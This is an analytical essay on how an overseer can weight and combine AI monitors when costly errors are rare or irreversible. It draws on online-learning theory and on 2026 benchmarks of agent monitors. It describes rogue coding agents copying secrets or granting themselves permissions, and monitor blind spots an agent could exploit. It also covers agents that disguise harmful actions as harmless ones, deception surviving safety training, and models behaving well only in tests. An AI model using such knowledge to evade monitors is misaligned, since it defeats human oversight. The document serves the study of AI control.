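Layers save money because an overseer can run a cheap test on everything and keep expensive tests for suspicious cases. But they can also recreate the apple-tasting problem inside the monitoring system. Suppose each of four layers examined only what the layer below had flagged, and caught 90% of the costly events that reached it. Together, the layers would catch about 66% of costly events. An event that the probes did not flag would never reach the reviewer, so the upper layers could not reveal how many events the bottom layer misses. If every layer examined everything and the layers failed independently, they would together miss one costly event in 10,000, but at a much higher cost.

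OpenAI evaluates its system with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are realistic, but someone had to notice them, so they include few that every monitor missed. Simulated attacks and red-teaming can fill part of that gap, but only with failures the testers think of. An audit of current traffic can find a failure that nobody foresaw, but only if the sample includes activity that no layer of the system flagged. By the rule of three, an audit would need about 3,000 clean results from such activity to show that fewer than one case in 1,000 hides a problem, and about 300,000 to show that fewer than one in 100,000 does.

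## What should the overseer aim for if some errors cannot be undone?

Regret adds up losses over a whole run, so many good rounds can make up for a bad one. Over a million rounds of the running example, the second-moment rate allows a regret of about 10,500. That is about 0.01 per round, but it equals the loss from ten misses. An overseer that loses money with each miss may accept this. But if the first miss could destroy the organization the overseer protects, there may be no later rounds to make up for it.

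An early version of *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning*, a paper on online investing by Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman, points out the same flaw in averaging returns. Losing everything is a return of −1 and doubling one's money is a return of +1, so the two average to zero, even though an investor who has lost everything has nothing left to double. Averaging the logarithm of 1 plus the return avoids this, because a total loss then counts as minus infinity.

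### Measuring bad outcomes

The *mean-variance* criterion, from Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, favors a high average reward and penalizes variation. Even-Dar and colleagues' version is the average reward minus the standard deviation, which measures how far rewards typically fall from their average. For losses, the overseer adds the standard deviation to the average loss and prefers a low total. In the running example, the totals per round are about 10.1 for the "nothing happens" advisor, 3.2 for the detector and 1.0 for the alarmist. The alarmist does best because it loses the same small amount in almost every round.

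*Conditional value at risk* is the average of the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Christianson, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, note that it equals the ordinary average when the share is 100% and approaches the worst possible outcome as the share shrinks to zero. For a share s, it is the lowest value that any cutoff c gives to

c + (average excess of losses over c) / s

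For the detector and the worst 1% of rounds, the best cutoff is 1. Only misses exceed it, and each one, occurring once in 100,000 rounds, does so by 999, so the average excess over all rounds is about 0.01. Dividing that excess by 0.01, the share of rounds considered, and adding the cutoff gives about 2.

| Rounds counted | "Nothing happens" | Detector | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |
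| Worst 10% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst 0.1% | 100 | 11 | 1 |
| Worst 0.001% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The alarmist ranks above the detector once the overseer counts only the worst 2% of rounds. In the last row, the detector looks no better than an advisor that never warns, even though it prevents nine out of ten misses.

These figures describe single rounds, so they don't show how false alarms add up. An overseer can instead look at the worst share of whole runs. In the worst 10% of runs of 10,000 rounds, the detector again does best, losing about 1,100 on average, compared with about 3,000 for the "nothing happens" advisor and about 10,000 for the alarmist. An overseer that wants to avoid a disastrous year should therefore apply the measure to whole years.

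Caring about bad outcomes also weakens the case for choosing advisors at random. Christianson and colleagues study a trader who sees prices one at a time and must decide when to accept one. Randomizing improves the guarantee on the trader's average outcome, but it does not help if the trader counts only the worst half of outcomes. An overseer that picks advisors at random likewise relies on luck in the round where an irreversible error could happen.

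### Why the best risk-adjusted record is out of reach

An overseer can use Hedge to match the advisor with the lowest total loss, but Even-Dar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can in general match the advisor with the best mean-variance score, even when there are only two advisors.

Their proof uses a steady advisor that earns 1/4 in every round and an erratic one that earns 0 or 2 at random in each of the first n rounds, then exactly 1 in each of the next n. At the halfway point, the steady advisor has the better score, 1/4 against 0. By the end, the erratic advisor leads with a score of 0.29, from an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71.

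Suppose an algorithm follows the steady advisor for the first half and then switches to the erratic one. By the end, its average reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.625, but its standard deviation has risen from 0 to 0.375, so its score is still 0.25. Giving the erratic advisor some weight from the start would reduce the score at the halfway point to below 0.25. The proof's inequalities imply a shortfall of at least about 0.01 at either the halfway point or the end, however large n is.

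Under ordinary regret, an overseer that switches to a better advisor incurs the same losses as that advisor from then on. Under a risk-adjusted measure, the overseer's earlier results still count towards its variance, so switching carries a penalty. The best advisor's *Sharpe ratio*, its average return divided by the standard deviation, is even harder to match. In one example, even an algorithm that knew every return in advance would reach at most 71% of the best advisor's ratio at one of two checkpoints.

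*Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) shows that mean-variance regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even without hostile sequences, when each advisor's results come from a fixed distribution and the learner sees all of them. An unsure learner's choices vary, and this variation counts as risk. If the learner picks the second of two advisors with probability p, and their averages differ by Δ, the variation adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the risk each round. In the worst case, the advisors' risk-adjusted scores are so close that the learner stays unsure throughout, while their averages are far apart, which makes Δ large.

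This effect is small in the running example. The detector and the "nothing happens" advisor differ by 0.08 per round on average, so uncertainty between them adds at most 0.0016. Vakili and colleagues also show that regret need not keep growing if one advisor leads by a fixed amount. The impossibility results mainly rule out a guarantee that holds for every set of advisors.

Even-Dar and colleagues also consider easier goals. An algorithm called Prod multiplies each advisor's weight by 1 plus the learning rate times its reward. For rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, they show that

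1.11 × (its average) − 0.466 × (its variance) ≥ 0.91 × (advisor's average) − 0.533 × (advisor's variance)

for every advisor, apart from a term that vanishes over time. Because the coefficients differ, Prod's average can stay about 18% below the best advisor's even when there is little variance.

The other approach penalizes a reward only for differing from the average of the last few rounds. If this window is short enough, regret per round can again shrink to zero, because old results eventually stop affecting the penalty. But the differences are squared, so a loss of 1,000 from one miss becomes a penalty of about a million. The detector's average penalty would then be about 10 per round, far above the alarmist's loss of 1, so an overseer using this goal would end up checking every round.

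The same researchers tested four algorithms on 469 stocks over 1,632 trading days. At every positive learning rate, all four did worse than an equal split that ignored past performance. Three did better with negative learning rates, which move money towards stocks that have done badly. But the data included only stocks that stayed in the S&P 500 throughout, and leaving out companies that failed probably made this strategy look better than it was. An overseer could make the same mistake by studying only organizations that are still operating after their incidents.

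### Holding the tail to a target

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, don't try to match the best advisor. Their method keeps conditional value at risk near a chosen target by adjusting one setting, such as how suspicious an action can be before the overseer blocks it:

1. Act with the current setting and observe the loss.
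2. Estimate the tail risk as the current cutoff plus the loss's excess over it, divided by s.
3. If the estimate is above the target, make the setting stricter. If it is below, relax it.
4. Update the cutoff from all past losses.

For any sequence of events, the average of the worst share of losses exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the target is fixed and a strict enough setting brings the loss to its minimum. In oversight, blocking everything also does harm, so a strict setting minimizes the loss only if the overseer leaves the harm from false alarms out of it. The overseer must also notice its misses, or it can't see its losses.

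Chen and colleagues tested the method as a filter for toxic responses from Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. A classifier stood in for human raters, and a version of it trained on biased data did the filtering. The method kept average toxicity in the worst 15% of rounds close to the target of 0.1, even when the researchers made toxic responses more common over time. A fixed filter calibrated on the first 1,000 samples was far stricter than necessary.

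Focusing on a smaller share of rounds makes the guarantee much weaker. If losses range from 0 to 1 and the overseer cares about the worst 1% of rounds, the constants in the proof give a bound of roughly 2,570/√T on the excess. This bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after more than 6 million rounds. The method may work much sooner in practice, as it did with the worst 15%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

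The tail average is hard to estimate because it depends on few observations. The worst 1% of 10,000 rounds is 100 rounds, and for the detector nearly all of them are false alarms. There is a 90% chance that the run contains no miss, in which case the overseer would estimate the tail average as 1. With one miss, the estimate would be about 11. The true value is 2, and no run of that length gives an estimate close to it. The overseer would need roughly 600,000 rounds to reduce the typical error to about 20%.

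*Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) gives a general version for learners that improve their decisions by following the slope of the tail risk. Its bound on the error in that slope is inversely proportional to the tail share and to the square root of the number of samples, so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% takes 100 times as many samples for the same bound. The paper assumes that losses vary smoothly without gaps, so the running example, where losses jump from 1 to 1,000, may be even harder.

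### When the first catastrophe ends the run

All these measures assign a catastrophe a numerical loss and combine it with other losses. One formulation of learning with catastrophes instead treats the whole run as a failure once a catastrophe occurs. An agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each episode. Its performance consists of its chance of ever causing a catastrophe and its reward if it doesn't. The agent should do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, which may be far worse than the best policy overall.

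The formulation assumes that such a policy exists and that a judge can recognize catastrophic behavior, even in imaginary cases. The agent can consult the judge before it acts in the real world but not during an episode. In principle, a trainer can search every possible situation before each episode, show the agent any catastrophe it would cause, and repeat until none remains. That search is too large to carry out, so a practical version uses a second AI system to look for situations in which the agent fails. The agent may still cause a catastrophe in a situation that the second system misses.

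The judge has to assess decisions as well as outcomes, because in some environments the outcome is bad whatever the agent does. In the running example, if every miss counts as a catastrophic decision, the alarmist is the only acceptable advisor. But if the detector misses only events that left no visible evidence, its silence may have been reasonable, even though the harm is just as great.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the chance of surviving the whole run. If an agent avoids catastrophe in round t with probability m(t), given that none has happened yet, its overall chance is

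m(1) × m(2) × … × m(T)

If a single miss were fatal, an overseer that always followed the detector would survive each round with probability 0.99999.

| Rounds | Chance of survival, detector | Chance of survival, "nothing happens" advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | practically zero |

A small risk per round is therefore not enough over a long run. Disaster can become almost certain as runs get longer, even if the average risk per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if the risk is 1/√T in each of T rounds, a run of 10,000 rounds has a 1% risk in each. Plaut and colleagues require the *total* extra risk, compared with a trusted mentor, to shrink towards zero.

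### Asking a mentor

In one model, an agent can ask a mentor what to do. The agent never observes the risk it has taken, so it can learn only from the mentor. It aims to survive nearly as often as the mentor would while asking in an ever smaller share of rounds.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that any agent whose rate of asking the mentor shrinks to zero can face situations in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never errs. In their proof, the possible situations form a line divided into many sections. One of two actions is safe in each section, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Each wrong action carries only a tiny risk, but the agent meets so many sections it has never asked about that the risks add up.

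Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections remain unknown, and the agent guesses wrong about half the time in those sections, which makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. If a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving is less than 1 in 50,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

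The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn without any risk of catastrophe. The mentor's advice must also carry over between similar situations: if an action was right in one case, using it in a nearby case adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between them. The agent then works as follows:

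1. With a small probability, ask the mentor and use the answer to update Hedge weights over the possible policies.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
3. If the mentor has never chosen that action in a sufficiently similar case, ask.
4. Otherwise, take the action.

Hedge limits how many errors the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits how dangerous each error can be. With both, the total extra risk and the share of cases the agent asks about shrink to zero.

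Unlike waiting for losses to correct the weights, this approach lets the mentor identify a dangerous action before anyone takes it. But the weights alone wouldn't protect the overseer in the running example. Hedge counts every disagreement with the mentor as a loss of 1 here, so an advisor that always reports "nothing wrong" would have an excellent record. The protection comes mostly from the unfamiliarity check, which helps only if dangerous cases look different from safe ones. An AI agent trying to evade oversight could make a harmful action resemble thousands of harmless ones.

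Similarity can also be misleading even when no one is being deceptive. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one character from one that deletes a company's records. Without some assumption about similar cases, a single error can be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding every error is impossible even in some classes that are easy to learn in the usual sense.

The bound on the number of questions is also high. If one feature describes each situation, it grows as T^(5/6), which, ignoring constants, means asking in about 10% of a million rounds. With ten features the share is about 72%, and halving it would take over 4 trillion times as many rounds. The theorem therefore supports asking about unfamiliar cases, but gives an overseer little reason to expect the questions to stop soon.

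The agent aims only to do about as well as the mentor, so the mentor's quality limits the agent's performance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for a high-stakes use is almost always safe, it may be better not to deploy the system.

### Doing nothing when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent without a mentor. In each round, the agent can abstain, which earns zero, or carry out its usual policy, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. It sees the policy's payoff only in rounds when it carries the policy out, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

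They assume that the usual policy works well in familiar situations and that results change at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The agent draws a boundary around the familiar situations at a distance of ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains beyond it. The distance is about 9 for 10,000 rounds and 14 for a million. The agent divides the area inside the boundary into small boxes and acts in each one until evidence shows that acting there does harm.

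In familiar situations, the agent therefore acts unless it has good evidence against doing so. Each error there is tolerable because losses can't grow too large within the boundary. Liaw and Plaut show that some such caution is necessary, because if situations can be unfamiliar enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would have been better.

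When situations are drawn from one fixed distribution, regret per round shrinks to zero, but slowly. With one feature, and ignoring constants, the bound improves on always abstaining only after about 24 million rounds. If very unfamiliar situations are fairly common, the agent also gives up any benefits of acting in them.

Two of the assumptions don't fit oversight well. An AI agent that reacts to being blocked doesn't produce situations from a fixed distribution, and a familiar-looking command can cause a loss of 1,000 without warning. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because any loss becomes small if the run is long enough. Their agent can therefore have low regret despite an early disaster if enough later rounds outweigh it.

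Abstaining is useful even without the theorem, but only if doing nothing is safe. If two monitors disagree about an unfamiliar action and no human is available, the overseer can leave the action undone. In the running example, each needless stop adds 1 to the loss, so the overseer can tolerate many of them.

### When waiting is dangerous

Sometimes a catastrophe is already on its way. If an intruder is copying data, for example, every minute spent waiting for advice adds to the risk. One model of this problem comes from work on *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which an agent can hand decisions to a human advisor. The model divides states of the world into safe ones, dangerous ones in which a catastrophe is approaching, and corrupted ones in which the agent can't rely on the rewards it observes.

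An earlier version required an advisor that never gave up any long-term value. In a dangerous state, each delay carries some risk, so only an advisor that already knew the best response could meet this requirement. The newer model requires reliable advice in safe states but allows the advisor to be slow in dangerous ones. The advisor must still almost always avoid bad actions and must sometimes take the best one.

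The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works. At regular intervals, it picks one by Thompson sampling and follows the best plan for it. When it can't tell whether an action is safe, it delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses that become too unlikely or that lead to plans it can't safely carry out.

In an example from this work, the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to find the right sequence of binary choices. The advisor searches at random but recognizes the right sequence when it reaches it. With 30 choices, the search takes on the order of a billion steps, compared with 30 for someone who knows the sequence. If each step has a 1 in 24 million chance of catastrophe, the advisor almost certainly fails, while someone who knows the sequence faces a risk of about 1 in a million.

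The agent can combine the advisor's judgment with its own hypotheses and do far better than the advisor alone. However, the bound on its chance of catastrophe shrinks only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of choices. Ignoring constants, the bound is 43% for 30 choices and 10% for 10,000. One of the agent's hypotheses must also be correct, which is a strong assumption for an attack nobody has seen before.

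An overseer should plan for delay, because waiting for a human can be riskier than acting. Suppose an intrusion has a 1% chance per minute of causing irreparable harm, and a human takes 30 minutes to respond. Waiting then carries a risk of about 26%. If freezing the affected accounts has only a 2% chance of serious harm, the overseer should freeze them and ask afterwards. People need to approve such emergency steps in advance, because the overseer won't have time to ask for permission.

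### What disagreement should trigger

The overseer can rely on the advisors' weights alone when it could withstand the worst plausible error many times, as with a monitor that sorts spam or flags wasted computing time. When an error might be irreversible, the overseer shouldn't ignore a warning just because the advisor has a low weight. It can still use the weights to decide which warnings a human reads first.

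Sending every disagreement to a human would not work in the running example, because the alarmist disagrees with the other two advisors in almost every round. The overseer should count only disagreements between advisors that examine the case and rarely give false alarms. If it consults a human whenever the detector warns, it needs about 10,000 checks in a million rounds. A perfect reviewer would then stop about 90 of the 100 costly events. The detector would miss the other ten, so no disagreement that counts would send them to the human.

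The overseer would have to catch 99.99% of costly events to have a 99% chance of avoiding any irreparable miss over those million rounds. Reweighting these three advisors can't achieve that unless the overseer follows the alarmist and checks everything. The overseer can do better by choosing what to check based on whether an action could be undone if it turned out to be harmful. Suppose only one round in 1,000 involves an irreversible action, and all the costly events fall in those rounds. A human could then review every irreversible action, whatever the advisors report, with 1,000 checks, a tenth as many as the detector's warnings require.

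Over 100 costly events, a reviewer who misses 1% would still let one through on average, and would have only a 37% chance of catching them all. Backups, spending limits and delays before deletions take effect can turn some irreparable errors into ordinary losses, which better weights can't do.

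## Do real AI monitors fit the assumptions behind these rules?

The detector in the running example catches 90% of costly events, gives false alarms in 1% of quiet rounds, and never gets better or worse. Real monitors don't fit these assumptions as well, and several groups measured their behavior in 2026.

Hedge's guarantee holds whatever the advisors do. But an overseer needs further assumptions to judge whether a warning is worth checking, or how long a good detector will keep its weight in a quiet stretch. It must assume that costly events are rare but frequent enough to count, that each advisor's error rates stay roughly constant, that different advisors err on different cases, and that an advisor's behavior in ordinary rounds helps predict its behavior in the rare costly ones.

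### Counting rare events

The largest public counts come from OpenAI, which monitors the AI agents it uses to write code. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as it stood in March. A monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each agent's actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest level.

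If "tens of millions" means 20 to 50 million, there was one moderate alert per 20,000 to 50,000 sessions. That is within a factor of five of the running example's one in 10,000, although a moderate alert is not necessarily a costly event. At 20 million sessions in five months, 10,000 sessions pass in less than two hours, so an overseer at that scale could quickly learn which advisors catch moderate incidents.

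A weighting rule could learn almost nothing about the worst errors, because after 20 million rounds it would still have no losses of this kind to work with. By the rule of three, zero top-level alerts in 20 million sessions puts the rate of such alerts below about one in 7 million. The rate of actual events could be higher, because the monitor can't raise an alert for events it doesn't recognize.

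The set of sessions that OpenAI monitors has also changed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. By October, OpenAI was monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which makes alert rates from before and after the change hard to compare.

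Confirmed incidents give a smaller and more selective count. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Even if these were the only events and were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about two to 13 per half-year. OpenAI also chose what to report, so the count depends partly on its disclosure policy.

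An overseer can tolerate a sixfold uncertainty if its detector is well above the break-even point. The detector in the running example is worth using as long as costly events happen more often than about once in 90,000 rounds. Many real monitors are closer to break-even.

### Measured error rates

*StepShield*, by Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), is the test most like the running example. They collected 127 incident patterns from real deployments, security databases and reports of AI failures, then had language models write records of coding agents at work, averaging about 13 steps each. The records came in pairs in which both agents had the same task, but one did it faithfully and the other went rogue at a known step, for example by copying secrets to an outside address.

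The main test used 108 rogue and 108 clean records, all based on incident patterns that were not used to develop the monitors. Each monitor was shown one step at a time, before the action took effect, and only its first warning counted. The table shows the measured rates for four monitors and what those rates would mean in the running example.

| Monitor | Rogue records caught | False alarms in clean records | False alarms per true warning | Expected loss over 10,000 rounds |
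|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 590 | 610 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 5.6% | 600 | 630 |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 100 | 210 |
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 9,000 | 7,900 |

The model o4-mini comes very close to the invented detector, which has an expected loss of 200. GPT-4.1-mini catches more but gives six times as many false alarms. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of its warnings would be true if 8.1% of records were rogue, the share in their largest test collection. At one event in 10,000, the share of true warnings is

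0.954 × 0.0001 / (0.954 × 0.0001 + 0.056 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0017

or about 0.2%. Checking these warnings can still pay. Over 10,000 rounds, the overseer would make about 560 needless checks, at a cost of 560, and prevent an expected loss of 954. This meets the earlier condition for heeding a detector, since 590 false alarms do less harm than one miss.

However, heeding GPT-4.1-mini is worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate is below about 9.5%. Its measured rate was 5.6% (six false alarms in 108 clean records), with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 11.6%. So even this carefully designed test did not establish whether an overseer facing events this rare would do better with this monitor than with none.

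Monitors do worse when they must warn before anything has visibly gone wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 records, half of which lead to an unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before that act, and each step looks innocent by itself. In one example, a university department gradually adjusts its admissions criteria to favor certain candidates. To count as useful, a monitor should miss at most 25% of the unethical records, and at least 70% of its warnings should be correct when 8% of cases are unethical. No model met both requirements. GPT-5.4 gave no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical records. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but 35% of its warnings would be correct at the 8% rate, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

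The 70% requirement is the wrong one for an overseer whose misses cause very large losses. GPT-4.1-mini would fail it badly at one event in 10,000 and still be worth using. The losses assumed in the running example give a more useful comparison of the two *PreAct-Bench* models. Over 10,000 rounds, Gemma would prevent a loss of 861 but cause a loss of about 1,400 through false alarms, so the overseer would do better to ignore it. GPT-5.4 would prevent a loss of about 690. It raised no false alarms on 500 ethical records, which can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 0.6%, but even that rate would add only 60 to the loss.

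A developer can often reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 samples, pairing each case of misbehavior with a harmless answer to the same task. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

How good that trade-off is depends on how rare the events are. In the running example, raising the catch rate by one percentage point reduces the total loss over 10,000 rounds by 10, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point increases it by 100. A developer who knows only that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm could easily tune the monitor in the wrong direction.

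### Rates that move

The same monitor can have very different error rates on another set of cases. In an appendix, Felicia and colleagues report results on 1,278 records from the patterns they used during development. On those records, GPT-4.1-mini's false-alarm rate was 36.4% instead of 5.6%, and it caught only 62% of rogue records. The fixed text patterns had a false-alarm rate of 18.6% instead of 77.8%, which made it lower than GPT-4.1-mini's. Felicia and colleagues attribute this to how they made the clean records, which were unusually easy for the text patterns and unusually hard for the language model.

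With the running example's costs, GPT-4.1-mini goes from slightly useful to harmful. At the higher rate, the overseer would lose 3,640 to false alarms over 10,000 rounds to prevent a loss of 620.

Such a shift also affects the weights. Under exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1, a monitor with a 5.6% false-alarm rate falls below the overseer's threshold near round 1,230, when there is still an 88% chance that no costly event has occurred. Fixed share, with the settings used earlier, would keep the monitor at about 0.6% of the weight, above the threshold of 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate rose to 36.4%, the monitor's weight would settle at the threshold. Dropping a monitor that gives so many false alarms may be right, but fixed share would also drop it if it had kept its full catch rate and a miss carried a loss of 10,000.

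Small changes in how a developer runs a monitor also affect its error rates. On the development records, replacing GPT-4.1-mini's detailed instructions with a simple question about whether each step was safe raised false alarms from 36% to 44% and cut the catch rate from 62% to 52%. Yang and colleagues found that asking monitors to quote evidence helped them catch plain safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. In *PreAct-Bench*, letting Qwen3-30B-A3B reason before answering nearly doubled its misses, from 27% to 52%. In their written reasoning, models in that family often treated official-looking procedures as proof of good faith, or judged each step without considering what the steps would lead to.

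Longer sessions give a monitor more chances to err. If steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5.6% over 13 steps corresponds to about 0.45% per step, and the same monitor would give a false alarm in about 36% of clean 100-step sessions. Many agents now work for far more than 100 steps, so an overseer needs to define a round carefully before using a published rate.

Error rates from tests are also hard to apply to real use. At a false alarm rate of 5.6%, OpenAI's monitor would have raised about 1.1 million false alarms in 20 million sessions, but it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts. Ordinary sessions may be much easier to judge than clean records that researchers paired with rogue ones. OpenAI may also require strong evidence before it counts an alert as moderate, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses. The alert counts are consistent with both explanations.

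Companies also replace their monitors. By October, OpenAI was describing a system with several layers instead of the single reviewer it had described in March. The weight an advisor earned while using one model is weak evidence of how reliable the next model will be, even if the name stays the same.

### Advisors that share their mistakes

Adding monitors helps only if they fail on different cases. Felicia and colleagues suggest combining o4-mini, which gives few false alarms, with GPT-4.1-mini, which catches more rogue records, but leave this to future work. Of 108 rogue records, o4-mini missed about 13 and GPT-4.1-mini missed five. If those five are among the 13, flagging a record when either monitor does catches no more than GPT-4.1-mini alone. If the misses are independent, it catches about 99.4%. We can't tell from the published averages which case is closer to the truth.

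Combining monitors can also make detection worse. StepShield includes a hybrid that uses the text patterns to decide high-confidence cases and passes the rest to GPT-4.1-mini. It caught 76% of rogue records and gave false alarms in 44% of clean ones, worse on both counts than GPT-4.1-mini alone. The patterns often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and those cases never reached GPT-4.1-mini.

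*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, September 2026) gives some evidence that different models can correct one another. In one experiment, small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google read 50 records of an AI agent at work, half of which contained hidden sabotage, and scored how suspicious each was from 0 to 10. Groups of three, one from each company, then discussed the record and tried to agree on a score. In the sabotage cases, the average of six group scores was more accurate overall than the average of 18 individual scores, and it was better in 19 of the 25 cases. Neither method gave any harmless record a high average score.

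The gain seems to depend on using different models. In two other experiments, one on estimating the number of disks in a jar and one on reviewing scientific papers, groups of three copies of one model did no better than the average of that model's separate answers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did not test copies in the sabotage experiment, but there is little reason to expect them to do better there.

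Statistics has a simple formula for how much is lost when errors overlap. If K advisors give scores of equal quality, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent advisors. Ten advisors with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. However many more the overseer adds, the total never exceeds 1/ρ, or 1.25. Advisors that run on one model have the same training and usually the same blind spots, so they may count as little more than one even if their instructions differ.

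For advisors that only warn or stay silent, overlap in misses and overlap in false alarms matter separately. Suppose the overseer has three detectors, each as good as the one in the running example, and checks whenever any of them warns. In the last row, 8% of costly events are missed by all three.

| | Costly events missed | Quiet rounds with a false alarm | Loss over 10,000 rounds if a miss costs 1,000 | Loss if a miss costs 10,000 |
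|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 1% | 200 | 1,100 |
| Three that always agree | 10% | 1% | 200 | 1,100 |
| Three that err independently | 0.1% | 3% | 300 | 310 |
| Three that share most misses but no false alarms | 8% | 3% | 380 | 1,100 |

If the loss from a miss is 1,000, even fully independent detectors aren't worth adding, because their extra false alarms do more harm than the prevented misses would have. If the loss is 10,000, adding independent detectors cuts the total loss by more than 70%, while adding detectors that share most of their misses brings almost no benefit. An overseer that judges independence by how often false alarms coincide could easily mistake theIIsecond kind for the first during a period without misses.

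Copies also distort the weights. Exponential weights count each copy as a separate advisor, so ten copies of the "nothing happens" advisor start with ten times the weight of one. The detector then falls below the threshold after only 46 false alarms instead of 69, which takes about 4,600 rounds. The overseer can prevent this by splitting one advisor's starting weight among the copies, if it knows they are copies.

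### When a good record is no guide

Suppose two advisors give identical advice in every ordinary round, but only one would warn of a costly event. Their losses are identical until that event occurs, so any rule that calculates weights from past advice and losses must give them equal weights until then, unless their starting weights differed. A lower learning rate, a weight floor or a logarithmic penalty can't help, because each applies the same operation to the same numbers.

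A Bayesian overseer faces the same limit. If it starts out 95% sure that its detector is sound, with a 5% chance that the detector would miss every costly event, it is still 95% sure after a million ordinary rounds. In the running example, this doubt raises the detector's expected loss over 10,000 rounds only from 200 to 245. It matters far more if a single miss would be irreparable. If a sound reviewer would have a 99% chance of catching 100 costly events in a row, a 5% doubt about whether the reviewer works at all lowers that chance to 94%.

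Weakness alone can produce such an advisor. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognize insecure code. Training cut its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero, with a 3% false alarm rate. But it missed 86% of programs that exploit loopholes in their tests. If 99 of every 100 incidents were insecure code, the monitor would still catch about 99% of incidents overall. Even after training on all the available kinds of misbehavior, the model missed 70% of unfamiliar loophole cases, compared with 49% before any training.

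StepShield reports on a monitor that enforces 23 categories of rules about what an agent may do. It caught 24% of the records of rogue behavior overall, but none of those in which an agent gave itself extra permissions or hijacked computing power.

A good record on one task may also be a poor guide to performance on the next. In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiments, Google's model counted disks and forecast football matches so well that its averaged answers beat those of the mixed groups, but it was the least accurate of the three models at spotting sabotage.

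Someone can also deliberately train an advisor to overlook a particular kind of case. Felicia and colleagues cite earlier research in which deceptive behavior survived standard safety training, so a developer can't assume that such training would remove the flaw. An agent that knows what a monitor overlooks could exploit it often enough that the failure is no longer rare.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in rare, new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to write new tests. A monitor's record on the old kinds of failure would have been little help in predicting whether it could catch the new ones.

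Planted events can expose an advisor that fails only in rare cases, provided the advisor treats them like real ones. Suppose the overseer's 5% doubt is split evenly between the possibility that the advisor would miss every costly event, planted or real, and the possibility that it recognizes tests and behaves well only in them. Catching a few planted events would rule out the first possibility, but no number of catches could bring the total doubt below about 2.6%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses whether test results carry over to real use together with the related problem of whether models notice that they are in a test.

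### Reweighting on real monitors

No published study appears to have tested online reweighting of AI monitors on rare events. StepShield, AutoMonitor-Bench and PreAct-Bench score each monitor on a fixed set of cases, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues give every score in an average the same weight. The experiments on truncation and heavy-tailed losses updated weights round by round, but they used artificial losses.

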